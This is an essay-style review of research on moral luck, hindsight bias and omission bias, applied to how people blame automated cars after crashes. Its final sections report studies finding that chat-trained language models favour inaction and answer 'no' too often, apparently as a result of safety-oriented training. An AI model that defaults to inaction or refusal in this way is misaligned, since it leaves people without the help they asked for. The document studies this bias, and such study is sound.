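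This is a problem for Alicke's culpable control model. On that model, a death on the stairs should have been shocking enough to make people exaggerate Garmess's negligence and blame him. Changing the weapon also changed how much people blamed Garmess for the same death, so negligence cannot be only an excuse for blaming him that people invent afterwards. But Nobes and colleagues accept that blame might also influence how negligent an agent seems.

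People seem to assume carelessness unless they are told otherwise. In *They Should Have Known Better*, Nobes and Martin used a story about Cynthia, who drives through a large pile of leaves at her brother's request. In one version the pile hides sticks, and in the other it hides two children, whom she kills. Participants who were told nothing about how careful she was rated her about as negligent as those who were told she was negligent. Many experiments on outcomes, including Cushman's, leave this information out and so may have overstated the direct effect of outcomes on blame. A developer who collects labels from short crash reports risks the same problem. If a report does not mention that the car slowed down, people may judge the car as though it had not.

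Kneer and Machery think it is a mistake to see more negligence after a bad outcome, because negligence depends on the risk at the time of the act. Nobes and colleagues interpret these judgments more charitably. Someone who reads that Garmess killed a burglar may never consider that the visitor could have been innocent. Someone who reads about the boyfriend has to consider it, and may learn something true about the risk by realising that Garmess should have called out first.

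But if Garmess should have called out before attacking the boyfriend, he should also have called out before attacking the burglar. Each group of readers may be reasoning sensibly from what it knows, yet the two groups rate the same conduct differently. This could explain why most of the difference disappears when people see both endings, since everyone then knows what might have happened.

### Why punishment follows outcomes

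Perceived negligence explains punishment less well. In Nobes and Martin's second leaf-pile study, 50 of 60 participants wanted to jail Cynthia if she was negligent and killed the children. Only 10 of 57 did if she killed them without being negligent, and nobody did if she was negligent but hit only sticks. Most people seemed to require both carelessness and harm for severe punishment. On this evidence, luck mainly benefits careless people who cause no harm, since those who do cause harm receive roughly the punishment one would expect for their negligence.

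Nobes and colleagues speculate that people's retributive impulses developed in a way that deters harm, even if people are not thinking about deterrence when they punish. There are also practical reasons to judge by outcome. As with the broken tea cup, harm is easier to see than carelessness. Baron and Hershey add that even when it is clear what someone knew, a general rule of punishing worse results more severely may set a clearer precedent for others.

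These are reasons for a certain system of sanctions, and a person can accept them while believing Anna and Beth are equally at fault. Likewise, a regulator could fine the company only for the Oak Street crash without thinking its car drove worse there than on Elm Street. But if a developer asks people what penalty a car's maker deserves, their answers will probably depend on the outcome, even when they compare both streets.

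### The puzzle of moral luck

Two 1976 papers by the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made moral luck a central topic. Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, but he has little to reproach himself for if no child appears. Nagel also mentions a parent who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath and rushes upstairs, not yet knowing whether the carelessness has ended in tragedy. The case of Anna and Beth closely resembles that of the parent.

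Two common beliefs conflict. One, the control principle, is that people are responsible only for what was within their control. The other is that the driver who kills a child is more blameworthy than the one who meets nobody. Philosophers call this resultant moral luck, because the luck is in the results. Nagel thought that luck also affects the situations people face, their characters and the causes of their choices. If people aren't responsible for anything that depends on luck, they may be responsible for very little.

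Williams describes a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a kind of regret that a bystander does not, and people would think less of him if he quickly got over it. The example shows that a person's moral relation to an event can depend on more than fault, although this regret is not the same as blame.

Some philosophers keep the control principle and deny resultant moral luck. Michael Zimmerman compares two would-be killers who fire in the same way, one of whom fails because a bird flies into the path of the bullet. In his view, the successful killer is responsible for more things, since he is responsible for a death, but he is not more responsible. Similarly, the Oak Street car might be at fault for an injury as well as for its speed, without being more at fault than the Elm Street car. This distinction explains why it seems natural to say more about the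 successful killer. But it is hard to keep the same reasoning from applying to someone who would have fired but never had the chance, since that person was also lucky. Zimmerman accepts that such a person can be just as blameworthy, which is much harder to believe than his claim about the two shooters.

Other writers who deny resultant moral luck attribute its appeal to people's ignorance of how careless someone was. An outcome can be evidence of carelessness, and people may keep treating it as evidence even when a thought experiment stipulates that two people were equally careless. The research on negligence fits this explanation well.

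Defenders of moral luck can reply that if people can be blameworthy for what they did, even though they faced the temptation partly by luck, it is unclear why luck in the results should be different. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whom Nobes and Martin discuss, offers another defence. He distinguishes luck that people cannot avoid from luck they choose to expose themselves to. Nobody thinks it unfair that one roulette player wins and another loses, because both chose to play. In the same way, a driver who chooses to take an unreasonable risk cannot complain about being blamed when it goes wrong. This seems a good argument that the unlucky driver has no complaint, but it does not show that a lucky driver who took the same risk is less at fault.

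*Doors, keys, and moral luck* replies to a philosopher who claimed to have solved the puzzle of moral luck. It objects that framing the puzzle in terms of blameworthiness is too narrow, drawing on Margaret Urban Walker, who argues that people should accept some responsibilities they did not choose or control. A driver who has hit a child through bad luck ought to stop, help and perhaps make amends. If everyone took responsibility only for what they controlled, people could rely on one another much less. On the same grounds, a company can have duties to a child injured by its car, whether or not the car was at fault.

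Kneer and Machery think their experiments largely dissolve the puzzle. It arises only if people hold both beliefs, and most people do not blame Anna more than Beth when they compare the two. Hartman, who defends moral luck, also locates the puzzle in a contradiction in people's ideas about responsibility, so there may be little to solve if most people don't hold contradictory ideas.

A critic can accept all the results and still reject this conclusion. Nagel assumed that people find the control principle convincing when they think about it, and he was puzzled that they do not live by it. A side-by-side comparison prompts people to apply the principle they endorse in theory, so it was always likely to produce equal ratings. The conflict he saw is between that principle and how people treat a single driver, which is closer to what the single-case study measured. Kneer and Machery themselves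 say that everyday moral and legal judgments usually concern a single case.

The critic seems right that a conflict remains, though perhaps a different one. If people abandon the harsher judgment of Anna as soon as they think of Beth, that judgment looks more like a habit they would correct than a belief in moral luck. The experiments weaken the argument that moral luck exists because nearly everyone believes in it on reflection. They cannot settle whether it exists, since most people could be wrong either way.

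### Which answer to use as a label

Suppose a developer shows a thousand people the Oak Street crash and another thousand the uneventful drive down Elm Street. If people judge cars as they judge mothers and toymakers, the first group will blame its car more. If all two thousand see both drives, most will probably blame the cars equally. Both surveys would accurately record what people think, but a system trained on the first survey would learn that the Oak Street car drove worse.

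The first survey is the better guide to how the public will react to a crash, because the public usually hears about one car at a time. The second survey is better for setting a speed rule, because the rule has to treat both streets alike. It is also fairly cheap to run. In one study, Kneer and Machery gave people a story about a toymaker and asked them to imagine two endings. A developer could do the same with any crash.

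Comparing the two endings shows whether someone treats the cars alike, but not whether they blame both too much. A person who has just read about an injured child may find it hard to judge how risky 20 mph would have seemed that morning, and may blame both cars for failing to expect her.

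## How knowing the outcome makes harm look foreseeable

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, reprinted in a medical safety journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. Some students learned no ending. Others read a final sentence that gave one of the four as the actual outcome, whether or not it was. All the students then estimated from the passage how probable each ending had been.

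Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, students who weren't told the outcome gave a 21% chance, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students rated an outcome as more probable when told it had happened, by an average of 11 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts seemed important to students. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some defeats, and students told that the British had won considered this much more important.

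Students who were told the ending might have learned something from it and sensibly revised their estimates. In a second experiment, Fischhoff ruled this out by telling students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Being told an ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9 points. He got almost the same result when he asked students to guess how other people who had not known the ending would have answered. Anyone who reviews another person's decision after an accident has to make a similar guess.

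Hindsight bias is fairly modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it described as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the two results are close. Both analyses found unusually large effects for general-knowledge questions, so the average may overstate the bias in realistic cases.

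Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and a d of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both also examined depressive symptoms and describe the null result in nearly the same words. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend a good deal on the people and the material.

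### From a flood to a verdict

Even a modest bias can affect blame. Markus Kneer, who also ran the study of Anna and Beth, and Izabela Skoczeń traced the steps from outcome to blame in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, 2023).

The main story concerns Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions against flooding in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood, so she spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version, the river stays low all season. In the other, an unforeseen storm floods the houses within hours, and a worker and his two children die.

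Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view" and whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood. The second question measures how probable a flood should have looked to her. Participants then rated whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (negligence), how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved.

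In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. Those who read about the flood thought a flood had been objectively more likely (d = 0.66) and that Ms Russel had weaker reasons for her confidence (0.78). They also considered her more negligent (0.61) and blameworthy (0.70), and wanted to punish her much more (1.18).

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The flood made people think that Ms Russel had poor reasons for her belief. People who thought so were more likely to say that she should have known about the risk, and those who said that blamed her more. After the researchers accounted for these two steps, the flood had no significant further effect on blame. By contrast, only about a third of its effect on punishment passed through judgments of objective probability and negligence, and the rest was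 direct.

Mediation analysis cannot establish the order of people's thoughts. Someone who wanted to blame Ms Russel from the start might have rated her reasons lower to justify the blame, as the culpable control model predicts, and the ratings would have looked much the same. An experiment that controls the probability directly, as one of the remedies below does, gives better evidence.

The results were similar for a story about driving. John tests a recently repaired car on a normally deserted highway and speeds through an intersection. Depending on the version, he meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver. Again, the crash affected blame through judgments of what John had reason to expect and whether he should have known better, while most of its effect on punishment was direct.

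### Why Kneer and Skoczeń call it a bias

Someone could accept these results and still deny that anybody made a mistake, because people may think the outcome should count when they judge how likely it was. If they do, they should still count it when they compare two cases that differ only in outcome.

Kneer and Skoczeń therefore showed 84 people both endings, one with Ms Russel and the other with a Ms Miller. About 80% gave the two farmers the same probabilities, counting answers within five points as the same because a 100-point slider is hard to set exactly. A similar share considered them equally negligent. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people do not, on reflection, think the outcome should affect either judgment, so those who let it affect them when they see only one case are making an error by their own standards.

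Kneer and Skoczeń are more tentative about blame. A majority blamed the two farmers equally, but the average difference was still moderate (d = 0.49). In the driving story, 86% blamed both drivers equally. In each story, only about half the participants gave equal punishments. Most of the others presumably think that results should affect punishment, so Kneer and Skoczeń do not call unequal punishment a bias in itself. But the effect was nearly twice as large when people saw only one farmer, which suggests that people who see a single disaster punish more than they themselves would think right.

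This test compares people's judgments with their own considered standards, which could be wrong. For example, someone who knows little about a river may have good reason to think it more dangerous after learning that it flooded.

### Three remedies

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways to reduce the bias. Some participants estimated the probability of a flood before they learned the ending. Others read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened. A third group read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows how much the flood still affected each judgment.

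| Remedy | Objective probability (d) | Negligence (d) | Blame (d) | Punishment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating the probability first | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Considering another ending | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Expert states the probability | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Writing down a probability beforehand did little to stop people from revising it upwards after the flood. Having reviewers record a risk estimate in advance may therefore not protect them from this bias, although the company would still have a useful record of what they once thought.

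Kneer and Skoczeń consider the expert the most effective remedy. The results with the expert also support their account of how outcomes affect blame, because the difference in negligence largely disappeared when they fixed the probability themselves. A small difference in blame remained, so the outcome seems to have some direct effect too. But the expert did not always work better than considering another ending. In the driving story, the outcome had no significant effect on blame when people considered another ending, while the expert reduced that effect only from 0.52 to 0.40.

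A developer who collects blame ratings could use both remedies by describing how the drive might have ended and stating how often children step out in such conditions. But the choice of figure then matters a great deal. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that expert estimates are so influential that courts should be careful about who provides them. An operator of automated cars would benefit from a low figure and could get one honestly by choosing a broad category. The chance that a child steps out is lower on an average street than outside a school, and lower outside a school at noon than beside a line of stopped cars at drop-off time.

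### Jurors and judges

This bias matters in negligence law because courts judge precautions after the harm has occurred. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant who skipped a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of an injury (P) times the size of the loss (L). P is supposed to be the probability given what the defendant should have known at the time.

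Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply the formula in hindsight by playing a recorded hearing of about half an hour to 76 Stanford students. In the hearing, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 to watch it through the winter. Without an operator, ice or a loose boat could block the river under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1,000,000, so the precaution is worth its cost if the chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10% a year.

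Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Others heard the same evidence as jurors, after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 24% of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. The evidence seems to favour the planners, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous sixty years (about 8%), and even then had not reached the height of the new bridge.

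For half of the jurors, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The warning made no difference, with 56% of these jurors finding the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Considering another ending had reduced the bias in Kneer and Skoczeń's study, but they gave participants that ending. The judge asked jurors to imagine other endings themselves, and nobody checked whether they did. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier studies that reduced the bias had made people state reasons why events might have turned out differently.

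The experiment was small, and a trial may encourage people to look for fault in a way that a planning meeting does not. The gap also does not prove that the jurors, rather than the planners, misjudged the river. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that planners might have an opposite "foresight bias" and underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. If so, engineers' estimates before a crash could also be too low. But this bias would not justify the jurors' verdict, because jurors are legally supposed to judge the city by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

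Professional training does not reliably remove the bias. In a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case but told only some of them the outcome. Those judges thought the outcome more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to find the defendant negligent. The two groups did not differ when asked whether harm in general was foreseeable, but Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the groups understood this question differently. Judges who knew the outcome probably had it in mind, while the others had to guess what sort of harm to consider.

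These judges were young, averaging 31, and more experience might reduce the bias. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. They found a significant hindsight bias only in the novices, and a simple warning reduced it. But each group was split between three conditions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias among the professionals. The warning result also conflicts with most earlier work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people has no discernible effect.

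Oeberst and Goeckenjan offer a reason why warnings about hindsight bias fail. After an event, people try to work out why it happened, and they give most weight to the facts that point towards it. This takes effort, and the bias disappears when people are too mentally occupied to do it. A longer, more careful inquiry could therefore make an accident look more inevitable, unless the investigators also ask how the same facts could have led to a different outcome.

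According to Temple Law School's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You*, an Idaho court held that expert testimony about hindsight bias would not help a jury decide whether a hospital was negligent, in effect because everyone knows the saying about hindsight. The experiments suggest that knowing the saying is not enough to prevent the bias. They also give little reason to think that testimony about the bias would have helped. The expert in the flood story talked about the river and did not mention hindsight.

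People who expect a biased judge may change how they behave beforehand. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) model auditors who expect judges to see them as more careless than they were, and who therefore take more care than is worth its cost. In the model, capping the auditors' liability or holding them liable only for gross negligence generally doesn't solve the problem.

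### When an accident is evidence

Some legal scholars think that courts worry too much about the influence of knowing the outcome. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision. Fischhoff made a related point in his original paper. Someone who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four identical wars may properly estimate their chances at above 50% after learning that they won a fifth.

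In a simplified version of the bridge example, the chance of a flood each winter is either 1% or 10%, and the city has no idea which. If it considers both equally likely, the expected risk is the average of the two, 5.5%.

Then the bridge floods. A flood is ten times as likely at a 10% risk as at a 1% risk, so the odds that the risk is 10% rise from 1:1 to 10:1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. The expected risk is now 10/11 × 10% plus 1/11 × 1%, or about 9.2%.

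Someone who raises their estimate from 5.5% to 9.2% after a flood is reasoning correctly. After a winter without a flood, they should instead lower it from 5.5% to about 5.3%. An observer who pays attention only to disasters never makes these small corrections, so their estimate ends up too high even though each upward revision was sound.

How much an accident should change an estimate of risk depends on how uncertain the risk was. If the city had known that the chance of a flood was exactly 5.5%, a flood would have been bad luck and the estimate should not change. The same is true of the roulette gamble in Baron and Hershey's experiment, because the students knew the odds.

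Even a correct update does not show that the city decided badly. Suppose the operator would cost $70,000 and would prevent the whole $1,000,000 loss. Before the flood, the expected loss was 5.5% of $1,000,000, or $55,000 a winter, so the city was right not to hire the operator. After the flood, the expected loss is about $92,000, so the city should hire the operator for next winter.

A critic can reply that the city should have found out which kind of river it had. The critic may be right, and can test the claim without mentioning the flood. With a reliable survey, the city would have hired the operator only if the risk was 10%. It would have paid $70,000 for the operator on a risky river or faced $10,000 in expected losses on a safe one, for an average of $40,000. Since the expected cost without a survey was $55,000, any survey cheaper than $15,000 was worth buying. If the city refused to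 pay $5,000 for one, it was careless whether or not the river flooded.

The objection therefore justifies part of what Kneer and Skoczeń observed. Their participants knew little about the river, so those who read about a flood had some reason to think a flood objectively more probable. They had much less reason to think worse of Ms Russel's grounds for expecting a dry season, particularly as nobody in the story saw the storm coming. Yet the second judgment was the one that led to more blame. Similarly, a juror in the Duluth case could sensibly have concluded that the bridge was more dangerous than it had seemed, but the judge had asked about the information available when the city decided.

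A crash can also be evidence of how fast a human driver was going, but this matters less for an automated car that logs its speed many times a second. Once investigators know from the log that the car was going 20 mph, the crash gives them no further information about its speed.

### Reviewing a machine's accident

To decide how fast the company's cars should pass schools after the Oak Street crash, its engineers should use the outcome along with every comparable drive on which nothing happened. A fleet can gather that evidence far faster than a city with one bridge. In the bridge example, the flood alone pointed strongly towards a risk of 10%, but a single flood in a hundred winters would make it almost certain that the risk was 1%. The risks on a street are much smaller, but the reasoning is the same. One injured child may justify a lower speed, and the record of uneventful drives helps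 the engineers decide how much lower.

Judging the original decision to drive at 20 mph is a separate task, better given to people who don't know about the crash. Oeberst and Goeckenjan similarly suggest showing expert witnesses in medical cases only what the doctor knew at the time. A company could end the car's log just before the child appears, mix it with logs from streets like Elm Street, and ask reviewers what speed they would choose on each. Oeberst and Goeckenjan admit that hiding the outcome can't work for a case everyone has heard about. For such a crash, the company could remove the location and change the details, or at least require reviewers to write down how the drive might have ended differently.

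Keeping the two tasks apart also helps the engineers learn. Fischhoff argues that people who think they could have predicted an event see little reason to change the beliefs that failed to predict it. If the engineers decide that any careful driver would have expected a child, they may look for a software fault and never notice that their own estimate of how often children run into the road was too low.

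The company may still be at fault for that estimate. Perhaps its cars had already braked for dozens of children outside schools and nobody had counted them. Investigators can check the fleet's records as they stood on the day before the crash.

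## Why harmful inaction is blamed less than harmful action

Suppose a third automated car is waiting at the kerb on Oak Street when its sensors detect a child about to run in front of a van. The car could pull out and block the van, probably giving the van's driver a minor injury. Many people will think of blaming the car if it pulls out and hurts the driver, but few will if it stays put and the van hits the child. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. A developer who trains cars on the judgments of people with this bias may teach the cars to stay at the kerb.

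### The founding experiments

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player facing the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, hoping to make Lendl ill. In another, Lendl orders it himself, and John says nothing, also hoping he will get ill. Of the students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a woman sees a crash and wants to protect the driver who caused it. In this case, 68% thought that staying silent while the police charged the wrong driver was less bad than lying to them.

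The students read the endings side by side and explained their ratings in writing. A similar comparison led most people to blame Anna and Beth equally, but it did not lead most students to judge John's silence and his recommendation equally. A developer who shows raters several versions of a crash can therefore expect to reduce the effect of outcomes, but not to remove omission bias. The bias also appears when people see only one version. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a preregistered replication by Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), each of 313 Americans read one ending of each story. They rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions (d = 0.45 to 0.47) and held the agent more responsible for the actions (d = 0.40 to 0.53).

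In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues described a patient with an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Forty-eight participants rated treatment and doing nothing from the position of a physician, a patient and a public health official. They usually preferred treatment, but in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) they rated doing nothing higher. With the risks swapped, they preferred the riskier treatment in only 3 of 144 comparisons. One participant who chose the greater risk explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

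Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron had already studied this kind of choice in vaccination. According to Jamison and colleagues, they found that people thought it less immoral to risk a child's death from flu by not vaccinating than to risk death from the vaccine's side effects, even when not vaccinating was at least as dangerous. Later researchers found the same pattern in parents' real decisions. Critics, notably Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, replied that vaccination is a poor test because some people will not consider any option that might kill a child, and because some of the studies asked for difficult trade-offs between probabilities instead of a simpler, clearer choice. The stories about John and the crash avoid both problems.

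People also give helpful actions little more credit than inaction with the same result. In a third experiment, a mechanic called Sam can switch a runaway train between a track with three men on it and a track with two. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it worse for Sam to switch the train towards the three men than to let it roll towards them, and nobody thought it better. But when the train headed for the two men instead, 10 thought it better for Sam to have sent it there and 9 thought it better for him to have left it there. Baron and Ritov later reported a similar asymmetry in *Reference points and omission bias*. A machine that learns from such ratings would be penalized more for an intervention that made things worse than it would be rewarded for one that made things better.

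### Harm as a by-product

People distinguish between kinds of harmful action too. In 2002, Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported a preference for indirect harm, in which people judge an action more leniently if the harm is a by-product than if it is inflicted directly. For example, a driver might escape a fire by shoving a van aside with their car, or by pulling out so sharply that the van swerves into a wall. The van's driver may suffer the same injury either way, but the second manoeuvre will probably seem less bad.

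Two preregistered replications, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, again found a preference for indirect harm. The effect was moderate (d of about 0.47) and smaller than the original study's 0.70. This preference is a problem for a car's designer because a van driver who is hurt indirectly is no better off than one who is hurt directly.

### Why omissions seem less bad

One explanation is that people don't think omissions cause harm. Of the 26 students who showed the bias when judging John's story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that he played a greater part in causing the harm when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings.

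Another story shows what participants may have meant by "cause". A soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he happens to be standing where his body blocks the signal, and he stays there. He does nothing in either version, but 14 of 27 participants judged him more harshly for blocking the signal. If he had been somewhere else, the message would have got through in the second version but not in the first.

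By this test, omission bias does little to reduce blame for the Oak Street car that hit the child. The child would have been safe if the car had not been there, even though the critics' complaint that it failed to slow down sounds like an omission. The car waiting at the kerb is a much clearer case of omission.

A second explanation is that an omission is usually weaker evidence of malice, since someone who fails to act may not have noticed the danger. Jamison and colleagues' participants saw harmful actions as more intentional than harmful omissions. But intention cannot be the whole explanation. In a variation by Spranca and colleagues, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same as when he recommended it, but 10 of those 33 still thought the recommendation more immoral.

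A third possibility is that omissions leave less evidence. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) describes perpetrators who could have rescued a victim but instead pressed a button to opt out. The button didn't affect the victim but recorded the choice, and participants judged these perpetrators as harshly as ones who directly caused a death. *The Omission Strategy* found that people exploit the leniency shown to omissions. In an economic game, one player could take another's money either by acting or by failing to act. Players chose the omission more often when a third person could punish them.

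Participants in Spranca and colleagues' experiments rarely said that evidence mattered. For example, only 4 of 27 thought that taking someone's change was worse if bystanders could see it. People may respond to evidence of a choice without realising it. Or the two experiments may have measured different things, since a theft that nobody sees can still clearly be a choice.

If the evidence explanation is right, machines should get less leniency than people for harmful inaction. A log might show that the car detected the child, evaluated blocking the van and rejected that option, which is much like pressing the opt-out button. A company worried about blame would then have a reason to keep less detailed logs, even though investigators need the detail to find out what went wrong.

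### Is the distinction a mistake?

Spranca and colleagues call the tendency a bias because they think that acting and not acting are morally equivalent when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. Many philosophers disagree and accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide may leave one person elsewhere to die to reach the five in time, but may not run over someone trapped on the road. Most people see a large difference between the two cases, even though one person dies and five live in each.

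Warren Quinn defended the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. He argued that if others could harm a person whenever this did more good overall, that person would have little control over their own body and life. The doctrine protects that control, which a stranger who fails to help does not take away.

Spranca and colleagues object that such defences rest on intuitions about cases, and that philosophers may share everyone else's biases. They also cite Jonathan Bennett, who argued that about the only clear difference between making something happen and letting it happen is that there are far more ways to let it happen, which seems morally irrelevant. Quinn's argument answers part of this because it gives a reason for the distinction rather than just appealing to a case.

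The doctrine fits some of the experiments better than others. It supports participants who thought Sam should not endanger two men to save three, although some defenders make an exception for redirecting an existing threat. It also helps explain why recommending the dressing seems worse than saying nothing, because John's duty not to poison Lendl is plausibly stronger than his duty to warn him.

But this defence gives little support to people who preferred the riskier option of withholding treatment from the patient with the infection. The same patient faces the risks of both options, so treatment sacrifices nobody for anyone else's benefit, and withholding it only makes brain damage more likely. Similarly, a single child faces the risks of both vaccination and the disease. The defence is weaker still when patients choose for themselves. If an official treats a whole population, the treatment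 may harm people whom the infection would have spared, but each of them had a better chance with the treatment.

The doctrine also permits some harm, though it makes harm harder to justify. Many of its defenders would let the waiting car give the van's driver a minor injury to save the child's life. A survey of blame would not show whether people objected to injuring the driver on principle or had never considered that the child would die if the car stayed at the kerb.

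### Language models and inaction

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models share this preference. They asked GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct either to advise people or to answer as a person would.

In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the problems about the common good, but they endorsed inaction more often in the moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did so whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so their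 answers do not seem to follow a rule against doing harm consistently.

The second study, with 474 people, tested whether answers stayed the same when the dilemmas were reworded in logically equivalent ways. It confirmed the stronger omission bias and also found that most of the models said "no" too often. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Rewording also affected people's answers somewhat, but Dolan reports that it affected the models' far more.

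A third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a human sample of 491. The models again showed both biases, so unfamiliar or extreme dilemmas did not cause them.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another was further trained as a chatbot, and a third, Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases. As Maier told Dolan, training meant to make the model behave well seems to have introduced these biases.

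This is good evidence about where Llama 3.1's biases came from, but it doesn't show which part of training was responsible. Chatbot training can include example answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, and practice at refusing harmful requests. Blame could have affected the training through the ratings if raters were harsher on advice to do something that might hurt someone than on advice to do nothing. The "no" bias is harder to explain this way, because answering "no" to "Do you stay on the call?" is advice to act. Practice at refusing requests may explain it better. Cheung and colleagues did not vary blame separately or test whether users follow the models' advice.

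### Newer models

Small changes in format, such as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", can alter a model's moral answers (Oh and Demberg, 2025, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*). In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) therefore varied the wording, order and labels separately for ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no", but this preference did not carry over to neutral labels. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no preference for either word, yet with neutral labels it favoured the answer that meant "yes". So not all newer models have a general tendency to say "no".

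In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias, which Huang did not, in 13 models using 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that recommends doing nothing both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. The table shows how seven of the models answered.

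| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas that were likely to bring out the bias. In a random sample from their larger pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended inaction in both versions only 8% of the time. They also had no human participants, so the table cannot show whether these models are more biased than people.

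Inaction in both versions is not always a mistake. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing might refuse to order the deer's death but feel no obligation to stop a friend from killing it. Lee and colleagues also give the example of advising a patient to have an operation that is already scheduled but advising against scheduling the same operation, which is much harder to defend.

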